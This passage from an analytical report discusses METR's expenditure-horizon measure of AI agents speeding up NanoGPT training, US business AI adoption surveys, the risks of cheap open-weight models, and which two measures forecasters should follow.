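|---|---|---|
| Confirmed speed-up | about 1.5% | about 1% |
| Horizon if people need $1,000 per 1% | $120 | $160 |
| Horizon if people need $2,500 per 1% | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| Horizon if people need $10,000 per 1% | $14,400 | $9,400 |
| Share of the speed-up that the project's maintainer would accept | about 60% | about 50% |

Opus 4.8's horizon of $3,300 is the budget at which the agent and a human do equally well, so using the agent saves nothing at that point. The user saves most by stopping earlier. With the full $10,000, people would be expected to make training 4% faster, compared with 1.5% for the agent.

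This is closer to a measure of deployment than the cost of an ARC-AGI task is. It includes the cost of experiments, which made up about 70% to 90% of most agents' spending, and it compares agents with skilled people who had already worked on the problem for two years. Because the project has a maintainer, METR could also find out how much of the agents' work anyone would use. The maintainer praised GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data but called the agents' changes "mostly fiddling with knobs". The acceptable part of Opus 4.8's speed-up was about 0.9%, which would have cost about $2,250 in human labour.

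The measure has several weaknesses:

- METR tested agents working alone, while most researchers use AI as an assistant.
- The agents' costs include chips, but the human estimate leaves them out. The two contributors said that they had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 each on computing.
- The $10,000 covers the agents' own runs and apparently not METR's checks afterwards, which involved running each claimed improvement at least 40 times.
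- METR believes its own harness wasted money on experiments, although it doubts that a better one would have changed the horizons much.
- The horizon has no finite value if an agent beats people at every budget.

NanoGPT is also unusually easy to check, since a training run takes less than two minutes. The results may already be out of date. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* notes that METR did not test Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

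### Falling prices and business adoption

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they have used AI in any business function during the past two weeks. Between November 2025 and January 2026, 18% had, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* puts the figure at 21.8% in late July 2026 and 24.6% in early October.

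Comparisons over longer periods are difficult because the Census Bureau has changed the question twice. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, explains that before November 2025 the question covered only the use of AI in producing goods or services. In October 2026 an executive order led the bureau to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The first two surveys with the new wording gave 24.2% and 25.0%.

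From mid-December 2025 to late July 2026, the share of businesses using AI rose by a little over a fifth, from 17.8% to 21.8%. Over almost the same period, the cost of scoring 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 fell 580-fold. Even a huge fall in the price of one ability therefore need not bring many new users within a few months. But the comparison can't show that prices don't matter, because a share of businesses can't rise 580-fold and the survey counts a firm that asks a chatbot one question the same as a firm that runs thousands of agents. Also, few businesses need grid puzzles solved, and DeepSeek's model came out only at the end of July.

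Other measures of adoption give very different levels:

- Weighted by employment, the Census Bureau's figure of 18% becomes 32%, because large firms use AI more.
- About 41% of individuals used generative AI for work in November 2025, according to Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*.
- More than half of businesses were paying for an AI product in September 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026).
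- In a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, 69% of firms used AI. But the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over three years.

Most firms that don't use AI say it doesn't apply to their operations, according to Garcia Luna (2026) in *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly*, so price does not seem to be their main obstacle. Tran (2026) suggests in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* that the biggest need may be basic training for businesses still experimenting with AI.

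Price matters more to firms that already use AI. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people, conducted in May and June. About one in five said that operating costs had limited their organisation's use of AI. Among the roughly 6% whose organisations profited most from AI, 18% said that costs had limited their organisation's use of coding agents, three times the share among other respondents. Michael Chui, a co-author, adds that companies' token use has grown faster than the price per token has fallen.

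In McKinsey's survey, the share of large organisations scaling up their use of AI agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year, while the share of smaller ones stayed at 22%. If price were the main barrier, one might expect falling prices to increase use among smaller organisations at least as much. Only 37% of respondents attributed any operating profit to AI, about the same as the year before. Respondents chose to take part, and McKinsey sells advice on using AI, so the levels are less reliable than the changes.

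Asking businesses about their plans has predicted the overall adoption rate better than any price curve could. In the survey of November 2025 to January 2026, their answers implied that 22% would be using AI within six months. In late July, 21.8% were using it.

### Cheap open-weight models and risk

When o3-preview set its record, only OpenAI could run it, and OpenAI could refuse to sell it. Anyone with suitable hardware can download and run DeepSeek's model, and DeepSeek can't take back the copies. A low cost also lets one person run many copies at once. For $1,000, a user can buy 50,000 attempts at an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle.

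Extra attempts help most when a computer can recognise a success. METR cites AlphaCode, an older programming system whose accuracy rose from almost zero to over 15% with 1,000 attempts per problem and to over 30% with a million. At two cents each, those attempts would cost $20 and $20,000 per problem. METR also cites Brown and colleagues, who found that without an automatic check, methods for choosing among many answers stop improving after several hundred samples. Attackers could therefore gain more from cheap copies of a model in hacking, where a program can often test whether an attack worked, than in work that an expert has to judge. Defenders can run the same models to look for weaknesses.

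No one knows whether cheap abstract reasoning in particular adds to these risks. A model can be good at grid puzzles, which are harmless in themselves, without being good at anything dangerous. Researchers could compare models with similar general ability but different ARC-AGI-3 scores to see whether the higher scorers are also better at breaking into unfamiliar computer systems. They could also take two copies of an open-weight model, train one on abstract puzzles, and test both on hazardous tasks. If the training improved only the puzzle scores, the fall in ARC-AGI costs would be weak evidence about risk.

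### Which two measures to follow

A forecaster who can track only two measures should track the score on the newest test and the cost of reaching a fixed score on realistic work. The newest test gives the earliest sign of an ability that no system had before, and developers have had the least time to train for it. The cost of realistic work shows when that ability becomes worth buying, if the cost includes failed attempts, checking and corrections.

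For the second measure, a fixed result on NanoGPT would be more durable than the expenditure horizon because it would still work if agents came to beat people at every budget. One could record the cost of using each new model to make training 1% faster, with changes that the maintainer accepts, and compare it with the $2,500 that people need. GDPval, a 2025 test based on economically valuable tasks, offers a similar comparison for other kinds of work. According to METR, GDPval's cost measures include expert review and human rework as well as the model's own cost.

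If the score on the newest test jumps while the cost of realistic work stays high, AI has a new ability, but wide use of it is probably still some way off. A fall in that cost without a rise in the score would probably lead more people to use the abilities that AI already has.
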